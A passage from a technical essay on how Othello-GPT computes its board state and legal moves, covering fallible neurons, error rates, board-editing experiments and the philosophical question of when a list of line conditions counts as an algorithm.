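| e2 or e3 belongs to the other player | 7 | active, wrong |
| e2 or e3 is empty | 6 | inactive |

The neuron was right about e2 and e3 in 37 of the 44 games in which it was active (84%). In the other seven, the move at e1 had captured along the edge or a diagonal, not down the column.

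L1N421's check that e2 is occupied is reliable. If e2 has appeared earlier in the move list, three attention heads in layer 0 keep another neuron, L0N377, off. If it has not, L0N377 becomes active and suppresses L1N421.

A reliable rule would also check who owned e2 and e3 before the move, and whether another disc closed the line. In layer 1, the network represents which squares are occupied much more reliably than who owns them, and L1N421 uses occupancy as a substitute for ownership. The same substitution was harmless in the loosened condition for c3 because the other tests in that condition guaranteed a capture, but the rule for e1 has no tests that guarantee one.

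Later computation corrected the mistake in all seven games. Probes showed the right owner by layer 3 or 4 in six games and by layer 1 in the other. In that one game, other components must have outweighed L1N421 within layer 1. Even when the neuron is right, it is only one of several influences. In the one case the note analyses in detail, the rule accounts for 20–25% of the shift towards "opponent". Two other neurons, which also push several squares in the column towards "opponent", supply about 30% of the layer 1 MLP's contribution.

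### Copying colours from earlier moves

The corrections may come partly from attention heads that use earlier versions of the board. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a write-up of a bachelor's thesis, Maar (2025) proposes that these heads copy each disc's colour from previous positions in the move list, taking a weighted average over roughly the last ten moves. Recent positions get more weight, as do positions where the disc has just flipped. In Maar's example, the network's board had d4 in the wrong colour at one move, but the heads corrected it at the next move because d4 had flipped two moves before the error.

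Maar tested this account by rebuilding the attention layers' output from a few board directions, including those for "flipped" and for the two players. Probes gave the same colour for the rebuilt and the real output on 81.8% of occupied squares, and agreement reached 97% for some combinations of layer, move number and square. Maar describes the account as a rough approximation. An average over past boards is also fallible, because it can preserve an old colour after a capture.

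The same heads seem to rely on another rule that can fail. Most attend either to moves an even number of steps back or to those an odd number back, which normally separates the two players. But after a pass, one player moves twice in a row, and the move list does not mark the pass. Maar found that the attention patterns hardly change from game to game, so a head that usually follows one player's moves would attend to the other player's moves from before the pass. Some other part of the network would have to correct for this.

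Baldwin trained probes that identify the next player with more than 99% accuracy and found that changing this information alters the network's predictions. The accuracy alone doesn't show that the network handles passes correctly, because if passes are rare enough, a probe that only distinguished odd from even moves could score just as well. Measuring errors separately in the moves after a pass would settle this and show whether passes cause a noticeable share of the network's mistakes.

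### Testing exact rules for captures

Maar also looked for neurons that compute captures exactly. The best example is L1N1411, whose weights suggest that it is active when a player places a disc on f6, g7 or h8 and captures along the diagonal back to c3. In the example with d4, this neuron recorded the disc as flipped. Maar found a second case where a single neuron with the expected weights caused a flip.

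Maar then tested whether such neurons explain flips in general. Each of his rules specifies the closing disc, the direction and the number of discs to flip, much like a line condition for a move already made. A neuron counted as following a rule if its average activity was at least 0.17 higher when the rule held. For each position, Maar left neurons alone if their rules held and fixed all others in the layer at their average activity. If the neurons he left alone compute the flips, the network's record of which discs have flipped should still change in the same way.

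The selected neurons did no better than a baseline with every neuron ablated, except in later layers, where the method left many neurons in place. Maar considers this mild evidence against the claim that individual neurons follow interpretable rules. He notes that his threshold was lenient, that he tested only one family of rules, and that his code may contain a bug, since he checked it thoroughly on only one example.

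The result is stronger evidence against exact capture neurons than against fallible ones. Maar compared the ablated network with the original network's own changes, including any wrong ones. When L1N421 misfires, no exact rule for a capture down the column holds, so the test would switch the neuron off, and the ablated network would differ from the original because the original had made a mistake. A board-state stage built from many unreliable rules could therefore fail Maar's test even if every neuron followed a simple rule. Repeating the test with rules like L1N421's would show how much of the failure this explains.

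### Arithmetic with partial rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) use "bag of heuristics" for a different kind of mechanism. They studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. Of these neurons, 91% matched a simple pattern. Some are active when one of the two numbers is even or lies in a certain range, and others when the result lies in a certain range.

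In arithmetic, one neuron raises the logits of the numbers between 150 and 180 when the result of a subtraction falls in that range. For 226 − 68, this raises the logit of the correct answer, 158, but also those of about 30 wrong answers. The correct answer ends up with the highest logit because many such rules each raise it slightly. No single range or parity rule is enough to determine the answer, whereas one satisfied line condition is enough to make an Othello move legal.

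This does not by itself make the arithmetic mechanism unreliable, because partial rules can be exact in combination. For example, the remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13 together identify any whole number from 0 to 1,000. But some of the language models' neurons stay inactive on prompts that fit their pattern, and the models get some sums wrong.

Nikankin and colleagues tested two explanations for these errors by comparing 50 prompts that Llama3-8B completed correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong matched more heuristic neurons on average than the correct ones, so a shortage of relevant neurons did not explain the errors. However, the neurons' combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker on those prompts. An Othello network could fail in the same way if it had a detector for every line condition but some detectors were not active enough.

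Switching off all arithmetic neurons of one type lowered accuracy on matching prompts by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Other types of rules still supported the right answer. Ablating line detectors in Othello-GPT also has partial effects, but there a backup neuron or a second capturing line is enough by itself to establish that a move is legal, whereas the remaining arithmetic neurons contribute only different partial facts about the answer.

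Nikankin and colleagues remark that heuristics would be enough to predict legal moves robustly in a board game. That is true if "heuristic" means any local rule, whether or not it can fail. Under the stricter definition, which counts only rules that can fail, a set of rules that gives the right answer on every board would be exact, however many rules it contained.

### How often the network is wrong

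Li and colleagues counted how often the network's most probable move was illegal:

| Network | Illegal top predictions |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% |
| Trained on championship games | 5.17% |
| Trained on random games without one of the four openings | 0.02% |
| Trained on random games | 0.01% |

Even when trained without a quarter of the game tree, the network made only one error in about 5,000 predictions. For the standard network, Maar measured an error rate of 0.007% on 1,024 games, or about four errors in 60,000 predictions. Studying the causes of such rare errors would require a much larger set of games.

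The championship network had far less training data and also seems to have a worse internal board. Even at the best layer, Li and colleagues' non-linear probes misclassified 9.4% of squares, compared with 1.7% for the random-game network. Cao and colleagues also cite Vafa and colleagues, who found that a championship-trained network can accept a move after one sequence and reject it after another that leads to the same board. Legality depends only on the board and the player to move, so a network with a correct board and an exact legality stage could not do this.

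Cao and colleagues report what looks like a much higher error rate for the random-game network. They generated 1,000 games by sampling each move from the network's output probabilities, and 11.5% of these games contained an illegal move. They also calculated the probability of an illegal move directly from the network's outputs and got 7.1% at move 58.

The caption for the second result describes it as the probability that the next move is illegal. According to the appendix, however, it is a cumulative probability:

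$$1 - \prod_{t' \le t}\big(1 - p(t')\big)$$

Here $p(t')$ is the total probability that the network gives to illegal moves at move $t'$. The result is the chance of at least one illegal move up to move $t$, averaged over the games that are still legal. The network therefore does not give 7.1% of its probability to illegal moves at move 58. The curve would tend to rise even if the risk per move stayed constant, so its rise doesn't show that later moves are harder. It ends below 11.5% at least partly because games with an illegal move, which tend to be riskier, drop out of the average.

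Spread over 58 moves, the 11.5% corresponds to a risk of about 0.2% per move. This is about 20 times the rate that Li and colleagues found, but they counted illegal top predictions, not illegal sampled moves. Sampling can produce an illegal move whenever one has any probability, even when a legal move ranks first.

In the games Nanda examined, illegal moves had log-probabilities of around −11, or about 0.0017% each. With 53 illegal squares, the total is about 0.09% per move, enough to produce an illegal move in about 5% of games even if the network ranked every legal move above every illegal one. A large part of the 11.5% may therefore come from these small probabilities rather than from mistakes about particular lines.

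Cao and colleagues also sort illegal moves by the rule they break:

- The square is occupied.
- The square is empty, but the move captures nothing.
- The move would be legal if it were the other player's turn.

These categories can help locate errors. Probability on occupied squares would suggest a fault in the tracking of empty squares, which is otherwise very reliable. Moves that are legal only for the opponent could come from confusion about whose turn it is, so they are the natural errors to look for after a pass. Non-capturing moves on empty squares are harder to trace, since either a wrong disc on the internal board or a line detector that responds too easily can make them look legal.

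Cao and colleagues further divide the non-capturing moves by whether the square touches no discs, only the mover's discs, or at least one opposing disc. This division could test whether the network uses the suspected rule about occupied neighbours. If it does, illegal squares that touch a disc should receive more probability than those that don't. Line detectors that respond weakly to partly met conditions could produce the same difference, so the test would also have to compare squares that satisfy equally large parts of a line condition.

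### Which stage makes the errors

Cao and colleagues trained probes to read the internal board from the network's last three layers. The probes are right on 99.4–99.5% of squares, which leaves about one wrong square for every three boards. Illegal top predictions are thousands of times rarer. Many wrong squares must therefore be harmless because no legal move depends on them, and some of the errors may come from the probes rather than the network.

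Errors are more common later in the game. Maar found that the board in each layer is very accurate up to a certain point in the move list and then gets worse. Nanda and colleagues also saw accuracy fall towards the end of the game, and in some positions no layer held a fully correct board. They could not tell whether the network had failed to compute the board or didn't need all of it to predict the legal moves.

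Editing the internal board separates the stages more directly. If researchers set the board themselves, any wrong prediction must come from the legality stage, from the edit, or from a mistake that was already on the board. Li and colleagues had already run the one-square test that Nanda and colleagues later repeated, and they included boards that no game can reach. These are the average numbers of wrong inclusions and omissions per position:

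| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, boards that a game can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, boards that no game can reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues, changing a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The test takes as many predictions as there are legal moves, so every illegal move included means one legal move is missed. Errors therefore come in pairs, and an average of 0.10 errors per edited position means that at most one position in 20 had any mistake.

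The legality stage made half as many errors on unreachable boards, where it should do worse if it depended on regularities found only in real games. This suggests that it applies something close to the actual rule to whatever board it receives. However, the evidence covers only small changes. Editing one square leaves most lines on the board as they were, so 1,000 edited boards don't amount to a test of all 960 line conditions.

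The unedited network also makes some errors by this measure, with an F1-score of 0.993 according to Maar. If that score compares the predicted set of legal moves with the actual set, it corresponds to about 0.1 errors on a board with seven legal moves. The network makes about as many errors after an edit, so the edits may add few errors.

Both teams repeated their edits in several layers, including late ones. Board directions can overlap with the vectors that raise a move's logit, so a late edit might change the output without passing through the line detectors. Baldwin avoided most of this problem by editing only one middle layer, and the examples still worked almost perfectly.

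One of Baldwin's failed edits shows how to tell the stages apart. Changing the colour of the disc on a1 should not have affected the legal moves in that position, but the network wrongly gave d2 a low probability. Probes showed that the edit had also changed b2, because the directions for a1 and b2 overlap. The legality stage had worked correctly, since the output was right for the board that the network now represented, though not for the one Baldwin intended.

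Another error also began on the internal board. When Baldwin changed the record of whose turn it was after the first layer, the network predicted nearly the right moves, plus two illegal ones with equal probability. The middle layers had rebuilt the board for the new player, but with some discs in the wrong colour.

Baldwin repeated the whole-board replacement in about 28,000 trials to test edits more broadly. The network gave the least probability to illegal moves when the replacement came after the fourth or fifth of its eight layers. When it came earlier, later attention heads largely restored the original board, and when it came later, it erased work the network had already begun on the legal moves. Because these trials change many squares at once, they are a harder test than single edits, but their errors still come from both failures of the legality stage and interference from the original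 game.

Together, these experiments suggest that most errors are more likely to come from the board-state stage than from the legality stage. The board-state stage contains a rule that has been shown to fail, its accuracy falls as games get longer, and in Baldwin's clearest failures the legality stage gave the right moves for a wrong board. The experiments don't rule out occasional failures in the legality stage, particularly on lines that the edited boards rarely contained.

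### What missing line conditions would look like

If the legality stage lacked a line condition, it would omit a legal move, not add an illegal one. The usual error rates would barely change. On a board with seven legal moves, the network could miss one completely and still have a legal top prediction and almost no probability on illegal moves. The top prediction could become illegal only if the missed move was the only legal one.

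An ablation by Maar shows that this measure can miss many errors. He removed most of what the last MLP normally receives, keeping only the output of layer 0 and of the last attention layer. The share of illegal top predictions rose from 0.007% to 0.061%, but the F1-score fell from 0.993 to 0.961. On a board with seven legal moves, a score of 0.961 would mean about one move wrongly included or omitted for every two positions.

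Different faults should leave different patterns:

| Fault | Typical mistake | When it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Missing line condition | A legal move gets a low score | Whenever that condition is the only one making the move legal |
| Wrong disc on the internal board | Several moves that depend on the disc become wrong together | After particular move histories, more often late in the game |
| Line detector that responds too easily | An illegal move gets a high score | On boards that nearly satisfy the condition |

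The conditions most likely to be missing are long and rare, such as those at distance 7, which affect a move's legality only if the move doesn't also capture along another line. But the 20 million training games contain about 1.2 billion positions, so even a condition that decided a move's legality in one position in a million would have done so about 1,200 times.

The results for the network that Chawla and colleagues retrained roughly limit how often it could miss a legal move completely. If it gave one of seven legal moves the logit of a typical illegal move, 9 below the other six, its score $\alpha$ on that board would be about 0.49. Its average $\alpha$ is 0.995, so if all boards had seven legal moves, this could happen on at most about one board in a hundred. A rare line condition could therefore be missing altogether without visibly affecting the average.

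Lin and colleagues suggested checking whether the network's errors correspond to rare cases that its rules handle badly, but no published study appears to have sorted omitted moves by line condition. Cao and colleagues' categories cover only illegal moves, so they don't capture legal moves that the network omits. Researchers could take boards on which exactly one condition makes a move legal and compare that move's probability with those of the other legal moves, separately for each flanking distance. They would need to exclude boards where a probe misreads any disc on the line. If moves that depend on long lines repeatedly received too little probability on correctly represented boards, the legality stage itself would be incomplete.

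## Whether a parallel list of checks is an algorithm

If the legality stage had a detector for every line condition and no false alarms, it would be exact, not a set of heuristics. One could still object that 960 separate checks don't amount to an algorithm. A reader who commented on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* argued that they can, because almost any fast parallel computation looks like unrelated rules when examined part by part.

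### The argument from circuits

One of the commenter's examples is the constant-depth adder, which computes carries in the flat form. For two binary numbers with digits $a_i$ and $b_i$, counted from the right starting at 0, the carry into column $i$ is

$$c_i = \bigvee_{j<i} \left[\, a_j \wedge b_j \wedge \bigwedge_{l=j+1}^{i-1} (a_l \vee b_l) \right]$$

For 8-bit numbers, this takes 28 AND gates, all working at once. A researcher who examined one of them might find that it is active when both numbers have a 1 in column 2 and columns 3 and 4 each contain at least one 1, but nothing about that gate alone would suggest addition.

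The other example is the legality program made of nested loops. Without the source code, the only sign of the loops is the order in which the program runs its checks. A parallel machine runs the checks at the same time, so there is no order to observe.

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, describe a similar loss of information. Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor has a version that divides and a version that subtracts repeatedly. On a Turing machine, a very simple model of a computer, that writes five as five marks, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so both versions become the same program. Nobody could tell from that program which version the programmer had in mind. Likewise, in Othello, writing out the loop that walks along each line, for a board of fixed size, gives the line conditions of the flat form. A complete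 account of every neuron could therefore fit both an unrolled loop and a list.

### One program for every board size

If we can't identify an algorithm by its parts, we need another criterion. The commenter proposes one from circuit complexity, the branch of computer science that studies how large and deep circuits have to be.

A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a circuit that adds 8-bit numbers can't add 9-bit numbers. To compare circuits with programs, which accept inputs of any length, theorists consider a family of circuits, one for each input size. Without further restrictions, such families can solve some problems that no program can. For example, no program can decide for every program whether it eventually halts, but a family of circuits can do this if the circuit for size $n$ ignores its input and always outputs the right answer for program number $n$. This counts as a solution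 because nobody has to provide a way to find those answers.

Theorists exclude these cases by requiring the family to be uniform, meaning that a single program prints the circuit for any given size $n$. They usually also limit the program's time or memory so it can't work out hard answers in advance and write them into the circuit. On this view, a parallel algorithm is a finite description that produces a circuit for every size, and a list of "heuristics" with such a description is an algorithm too.

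The flat form of the legality rule passes easily:

```
for each square s on an n×n board:
    for each of the 8 directions d:
        for k = 2, 3, ... while s + kd is on the board:
            print "s is empty,
                   s+d to s+(k-1)d hold opposing discs,
                   s+kd holds the mover's disc"
```

For $n=8$ the program prints all 1,036 conditions, including those for the centre squares. In general it prints

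$$\tfrac{2}{3}(n-1)(n-2)(5n-3)$$

conditions, so the list grows roughly with the cube of the board's side. If gates can take any number of inputs, the depth doesn't grow at all. One layer of ANDs and one layer of ORs are enough on any board.

Other rules have no such compact list. Suppose a game allowed a move only when the number of black discs in a row was odd. Changing whether any one square was black would change the answer, so every AND would have to test every square. An OR of ANDs would need 128 ANDs for a row of eight squares. Applying the same rule to all 64 squares of a board would take about 9 quintillion, though a short program could print that list too.

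A short generator is therefore a weak requirement. A short program can print a complete lookup table for a rule by running the rule on every possible input and recording the results. If a short generator were enough, the table of 2.5 trillion entries for c3 would be as good an algorithm as the 17 line conditions. Limiting how fast the circuits can grow with $n$ rules out the table, whose size grows exponentially, but still allows the flat form.

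### A single board size

Othello-GPT works on one board size, and uniformity is a property of infinite families. Any finite circuit belongs to a uniform family. Take a circuit for the 8×8 board that is as irregular as you like, perhaps with a few wrong conditions, and write this program:

```
if n = 8: print the stored circuit
otherwise: print the line conditions for an n×n board
```

The program is finite and prints a circuit for every size, so the family is uniform. Limits on growth don't help either, because one exception at $n=8$ doesn't affect how the family grows. Uniformity alone is therefore not enough to distinguish a principled mechanism from an arbitrary one when there is only one size.

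The natural repair is to compare the lengths of the generating programs. The program with the stored circuit has to contain the whole circuit, while the one with loops takes a few lines. This comparison makes sense for a single board size, and it keeps the intuition behind the commenter's argument. But it turns a yes-or-no question into one of degree, and the lengths depend on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for "all lines on a grid" would shorten the loops. Such differences hardly matter for long programs, but they could for a program of a few lines.

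It is also hard to decide whether to describe the ideal list of 960 conditions or the network's actual neurons. The ideal list has a short description, but the neurons group conditions together, are redundant to varying degrees and miss some boards. Each irregularity that differs from square to square makes an exact description longer. A researcher could treat the irregularities as noise and leave them out, but then whether the network counts as running an algorithm depends partly on what they left out.

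### Where the regularity comes from

Even a perfectly regular list wouldn't show that the network contains a generator or that training used one. The training games came from a program that applies the same rule on every square, so a network that learned all 960 conditions one at a time would also end up with a regular list. Similarly, a child who memorises the multiplication table entry by entry has learned something a two-line program could print, but may be unable to work out 13 × 17.

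The commenter grants that the generating rule is only implicit in a trained network, and asks whether gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, tends to find circuits that a short rule could generate. If it does, that tendency could replace an explicit algorithm in arguments about how networks generalise. The weights would not contain the rule's loops, but training would tend towards the circuits those loops would generate.

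Correct predictions in new games would not show a preference for short generators, because a list of separately learned conditions also generalises well to new boards. The condition that c3 captures to the right at distance 2 tests three squares and ignores the other 23 on c3's lines. It therefore covers about 94 billion ways to fill those 23 squares, and the network saw almost none of them in training. The preference would show up only if training withheld one of the line conditions and the network still learned it from the others.

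A network also doesn't have to learn the short textbook circuit for a task. *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition* describes a network trained to add two 8-bit numbers. Its author had hoped to find something like a standard adder, but neurons can add in ways that logic gates can't. If a neuron weights each digit by its place value, its input is the sum, without any carrying. The weighted sums that check a whole Othello direction at once rely on the same ability.

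### When two procedures are the same algorithm

People who call the flat form a mere list usually regard another procedure, such as the loop or the scan form, as the real algorithm. Whether that distinction is fair depends on when two procedures count as the same algorithm, and computer scientists have proposed several standards for deciding this.

The loosest standard is input-output equality, which counts two procedures as the same algorithm if they always give the same answers. The flat form, scan form and lookup table are then all one algorithm. Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, considers this standard much too coarse. Two methods for finding the lowest-weight set of links that connects all points of a network would count as the same algorithm, even if one is fast and the other tries every possible set. Requiring identical code is too strict,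 because adding a comment to a program would then change the algorithm.

Blass and colleagues discuss an intermediate standard, behavioural equivalence, which compares procedures step by step. It requires them to have the same possible states, the same starting states and the same rule for moving from one state to the next. *Interactive Small-Step Algorithms I* (2007) uses a related definition for algorithms that exchange information with their surroundings, and also requires the same vocabulary and labels.

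If each round of partial results counts as a step, the scan form takes six steps and the flat form takes one, so they are different algorithms. If the whole legality calculation counts as a single step, they are the same algorithm, because both start with the same board and end with the same legal moves. Blass and colleagues apply this reasoning to a more extreme pair of programs. One is a decision tree that looks up six of 63 yes-or-no facts, choosing each one according to the previous answer. The other looks up all 63 and has a separate rule for each of the $2^{63}$ combinations. They accept that the two are the same algorithm if each does everything in one step. They argue that anyone who cares about the difference in work should describe the programs in enough detail for the work to appear in the states.

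*Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, which are records of what happens as a program runs. Under this definition, two differently written programs can express the same algorithm. Whether the flat form and the scan form do so again depends on whether the traces include partial results.

In a neural network, it is natural to treat each layer as one step, and researchers can inspect the residual stream after each layer. A scan spread over several layers would leave partial results there, such as "the run of opposing discs from e3 to the right ends at one of the mover's discs". The flat form would compute the line conditions from the board without these partial results. By this standard, the two are different algorithms, and researchers could distinguish them by experiment.

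The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and procedures it uses, and the implementational level covers how physical parts carry these out. The flat form and the scan form agree at the computational level and differ at the algorithmic one, so for Marr they would be two different algorithms for legality.

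His levels also help sort the findings about Othello-GPT. Labelling discs as the mover's or the opponent's is a choice of representation, so it belongs to the algorithmic level. Which conditions share a neuron and which neurons serve as backups would be details of implementation. Errors matter at the computational level because, strictly speaking, a mechanism that is sometimes wrong computes a different function.

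Doubrovinski replaces the yes-or-no question with a distance between programs. Two programs are close if a chain of rewriting programs, all with short descriptions, turns one into the other. Each rewriting program must preserve the behaviour of every program, not just these two. The rule for multiplying out brackets in a logical formula meets this requirement, so the flat form and the scan form are close.

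Unfortunately, this puts the lookup table close to both of them as well. One can store the table as an inactive comment in the flat-form program. A short, general rewriting program can then try every board, confirm that the table and the flat-form program give the same answers, and swap them. The check would be hopelessly slow, but running time doesn't count toward the distance. Doubrovinski proves that the distance between programs for the same function can be arbitrarily large. The proof relies on the fact that no procedure can list all the programs that compute a given function. For formulas about a single finite board, however, a procedure can list them all. The distance, like uniformity, is therefore of little use for classifying exact mechanisms of one fixed size.

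### From the scan form to the flat form in small changes

The step-by-step standard separates the scan form from the flat form, but a series of small changes connects them. Let $R(t,d)$ again be true when a run of opposing discs from $t$ in direction $d$ ends at one of the mover's discs. For any $j$ from 1 to 7, the following formula is an exact test of whether a move at $s$ captures in direction $d$, with $R$ false if the square is off the board:

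$$\text{empty}(s) \wedge \left( \bigvee_{k=2}^{j} \left[\, \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k-1} \text{opp}(s+id) \wedge \text{own}(s+kd) \right] \vee \left[\, \bigwedge_{i=1}^{j-1} \text{opp}(s+id) \wedge R(s+jd,\,d) \right] \right)$$

It checks captures up to distance $j$ separately, as in the flat form, and uses the scan form's partial results for longer captures. With $j=1$ there is nothing to check separately, so it reduces to the scan form. With $j=7$ the last square is at the edge and $R$ is always false, so it reduces to the flat form.

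| $j$ | Line conditions checked separately | Shared partial results | Steps in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (scan form) | 0 | 336 | 6 |
| 2 | 336 | 260 | 6 |
| 3 | 596 | 192 | 5 |
| 4 | 788 | 132 | 4 |
| 5 | 920 | 80 | 3 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 36 | 2 |
| 7 (flat form) | 1,036 | 0 | 1 |

The counts cover all 64 starting squares and leave out the ANDs that attach a partial result to the played square. The only change from each version to the next is that one more partial result is written out in full, which hardly looks like a new algorithm, yet these changes turn the scan in the first version into the list in the last.

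Blass and colleagues build the same kind of series for their decision tree. Each program looks up the first $k$ facts at once, uses a table to find its place in the tree, and continues one question at a time. The series runs from the tree itself at $k=1$ to the giant table at $k=63$. They conclude that no precise definition can capture what people mean by "the same algorithm". If each program in such a series is the same algorithm as the next, the first must be the same as the last, which many people would deny.

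A scan and a list still differ, even without a sharp boundary between them, just as a grain of sand differs from a heap. Blass and colleagues suggest that whether two algorithms are the same depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to run a program cares about its running time, while someone who wants to extend it to new problems cares more about the underlying idea.

What interpretability researchers need to know also depends on their purpose. To predict errors in ordinary games, they only need to know whether the legality stage is exact. To predict the effect of damage, they need to know which partial results the conditions share. In the scan form, a fault in the partial result for d3 to the right would affect captures from c3, b3 and a3, while in the flat form a fault in one AND affects only one condition. To judge whether the mechanism could extend to a larger board, they need to know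 whether any part of it corresponds to the loops that generate the conditions.

### Exact answers from a lookup table

Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing that produces it, so even perfect answers on every input would not be enough. He imagines a machine that can reply sensibly in any typed conversation of up to an hour. Its programmers have listed every conversation of that length in which one party's replies are sensible. After each remark, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin in the same way as the current one, picks one at random and types the next sentence from it. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though its replies are always sensible.

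Block's claim is about intelligence, not algorithms. His machine does run an algorithm, since it searches a list. The suspicion that a system could give the right answer in every case without grasping the rule also applies to Othello. The 2.5-trillion-entry table for c3 is a fair counterpart to his machine, because someone has to settle every entry beforehand. The flat form is less extreme because each of its conditions ignores most of the board and so covers a huge number of boards that nobody listed. But it still has a separate condition for each combination of square, direction and distance.

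Block also describes a variant of the machine that stores the conversations as a tree, so that those with the same beginning share a branch. This avoids an enormous amount of duplication, but Block considers the variant no more intelligent than the original. If he is right, sharing partial results, as the scan form does, does not by itself turn a list into an understanding of the rule, and the scan form has no advantage over the flat form in this respect.

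It's less clear what would make the difference. Block says that his machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, perhaps the use of abstract principles for learning and solving problems, but admits that he can't say much more. He also stresses that the cleverness of the replies belongs to the programmers who thought of them. Nobody wrote Othello-GPT's line detectors, so this point doesn't apply directly to it, although Block allows that the list of conversations could in principle arise without programmers.

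Some objections to Block's machine also apply to Othello. One is that the machine could never exist, because with $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences to choose from and 100 sentences in an hour, its list would have $10^{1500}$ entries. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible to show that sensible replies don't guarantee intelligence. He then considers an amended definition, under which sensible replies count as intelligent only if the system avoids an exponential explosion in the work required. He argues that adopting this definition concedes his point, since it sets a condition on the internal processing. Applied to Othello boards of growing size, the condition would accept the flat form and reject the full table. But Block notes that "avoiding" an explosion could just mean postponing it for long enough. If the board is fixed at 8×8, a table for one line at a time stays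 at 6,561 entries.

Another objection is that the machine works only for conversations up to a fixed length, much as a legality circuit works only for a fixed board. Block answers that people don't live forever either. His imagined critic replies that people could continue indefinitely if they had unlimited memory and never tired, while the machine could not. Block grants this, but points out that explaining what such an idealisation leaves unchanged requires referring to people's internal mechanisms. Judging the claim that a legality mechanism "would work on a larger board" also requires knowing the mechanism, because extending the loops means changing one number, while extending the flat form means adding thousands of conditions.

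*Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes Block's conclusion, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows its lack of intelligence. This reply is hard to apply to legality on a fixed board, where an exact table and an exact scan behave identically on every possible input. Any difference in behaviour would have to appear elsewhere, such as in what the system learns from incomplete training or how it responds to damage.

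### The claim by Lin and colleagues

Lin and colleagues contrast heuristics with a "crisp algorithm with a short description length", which is close to the commenter's own standard and does not depend on whether the algorithm's parts run in parallel. They state this contrast as a conjecture, mainly about how the network works out who owns each disc, where it has good support. The rule they traced to neuron L1N421 is sometimes wrong, and they report that it does not carry over to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. A list of such rules would need its exceptions written out square by square, so there is no obvious short description that would generate it.

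Their evidence on the legality stage is more ambiguous. Pattern neurons detect the conditions of a rule that has a short generator, and the neurons' high F1-scores make gross irregularities in what they detect unlikely. If the description only has to cover the conditions, the legality stage could meet Lin and colleagues' standard for a crisp algorithm even though it consists of hundreds of separate detectors. If the description must also cover how the neurons divide up the conditions, it could be much longer. They did not measure the length of either description.

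They also say they cannot rule out a single succinct algorithm operating alongside the independent rules. This caution is reasonable because the network has so much spare capacity. They point out that a model of the same size can learn chess, a far larger game, and that the spare capacity may have let Othello-GPT memorise many rules. A search that looks for neurons one at a time could easily miss a second mechanism, especially one whose partial results were spread over many neurons.

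They planned to rebuild Othello-GPT by hand from the rules they discovered. Rebuilding the legality stage this way would show how much of the network's behaviour a few nested loops can reproduce and how many corrections for individual squares a programmer would have to add.

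## Tests of whether a legality mechanism is compact or unified

A list of 960 separate detectors and a scan along each line can both be exact, so accuracy can't distinguish them. They differ in how compact they are (how much shorter their description is than a list of every case) and how unified they are (how many cases share the same parts, so that changing one part changes all of those cases). Neither property has a standard test. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that mechanistic interpretability researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

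A legality mechanism can be compact without being unified. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, counts a pattern in data as real if some description of it is shorter than a full listing and predicts better than chance. The flat OR of line conditions passes this test because, for c3, it replaces a table of 2.5 trillion boards with 17 conditions. Freeborn proposes that deep learning systems usually have a "fractured" understanding, spread over locally reliable fragments instead of a few reusable principles. The flat form also fits this description.

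Five criteria cover most of what people seem to mean by a compact or unified legality mechanism: it has a short description, applies the same computation at every square, shares partial results among several squares, has a single point of control, and predicts correctly for line conditions absent from training.

### The length of a description

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) argues that one measurable way to improve an explanation of a network is to shorten it while keeping it faithful. For the legality rule, one can calculate how much this could improve the explanation.

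Suppose a sender transmits the 960 line conditions to a receiver who doesn't know that Othello captures run in straight lines. The receiver knows only that each condition is an AND with one empty square, one of the mover's discs and one to six opposing discs, which could be anywhere on the board. The sender spends 3 bits on the flanking distance $k$ and then picks out the squares, which takes

$$3 + \log_2\left[64 \cdot 63 \cdot \binom{62}{k-1}\right] \text{ bits}$$

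There are 64 choices for the empty square and 63 for the mover's disc, and the binomial coefficient $\binom{62}{k-1}$ counts the ways to place the $k-1$ opposing discs on the other 62 squares.

| Distance $k$ | Conditions | Bits per condition | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 304 | 20.9 | 6,363 |
| 3 | 228 | 25.9 | 5,897 |
| 4 | 180 | 30.2 | 5,433 |
| 5 | 132 | 34.1 | 4,497 |
| 6 | 80 | 37.6 | 3,008 |
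| 7 | 36 | 40.9 | 1,471 |
| Total | 960 | | 26,669 |

So the list takes about 27,000 bits. Some of those bits record the order of the conditions, which is irrelevant to an OR. There are 960! possible orders, or about $2^{8132}$, so a code that ignores order needs about 18,500 bits. This Python program prints the same list:

```
R=range
for x in R(8):
 for y in R(8):
  if {x,y}<={3,4}:continue
  for a in(-1,0,1):
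   for b in(-1,0,1):
    for k in R(2,8):
     u,v=x+k*a,y+k*b
     if(a or b)and 0<=u<8 and 0<=v<8:print("empty",(x,y),"opp",[(x+i*a,y+i*b)for i in R(1,k)],"own",(u,v))
```

It has about 250 characters, or 2,000 bits at eight bits each, so it is 9 to 13 times shorter than the list.

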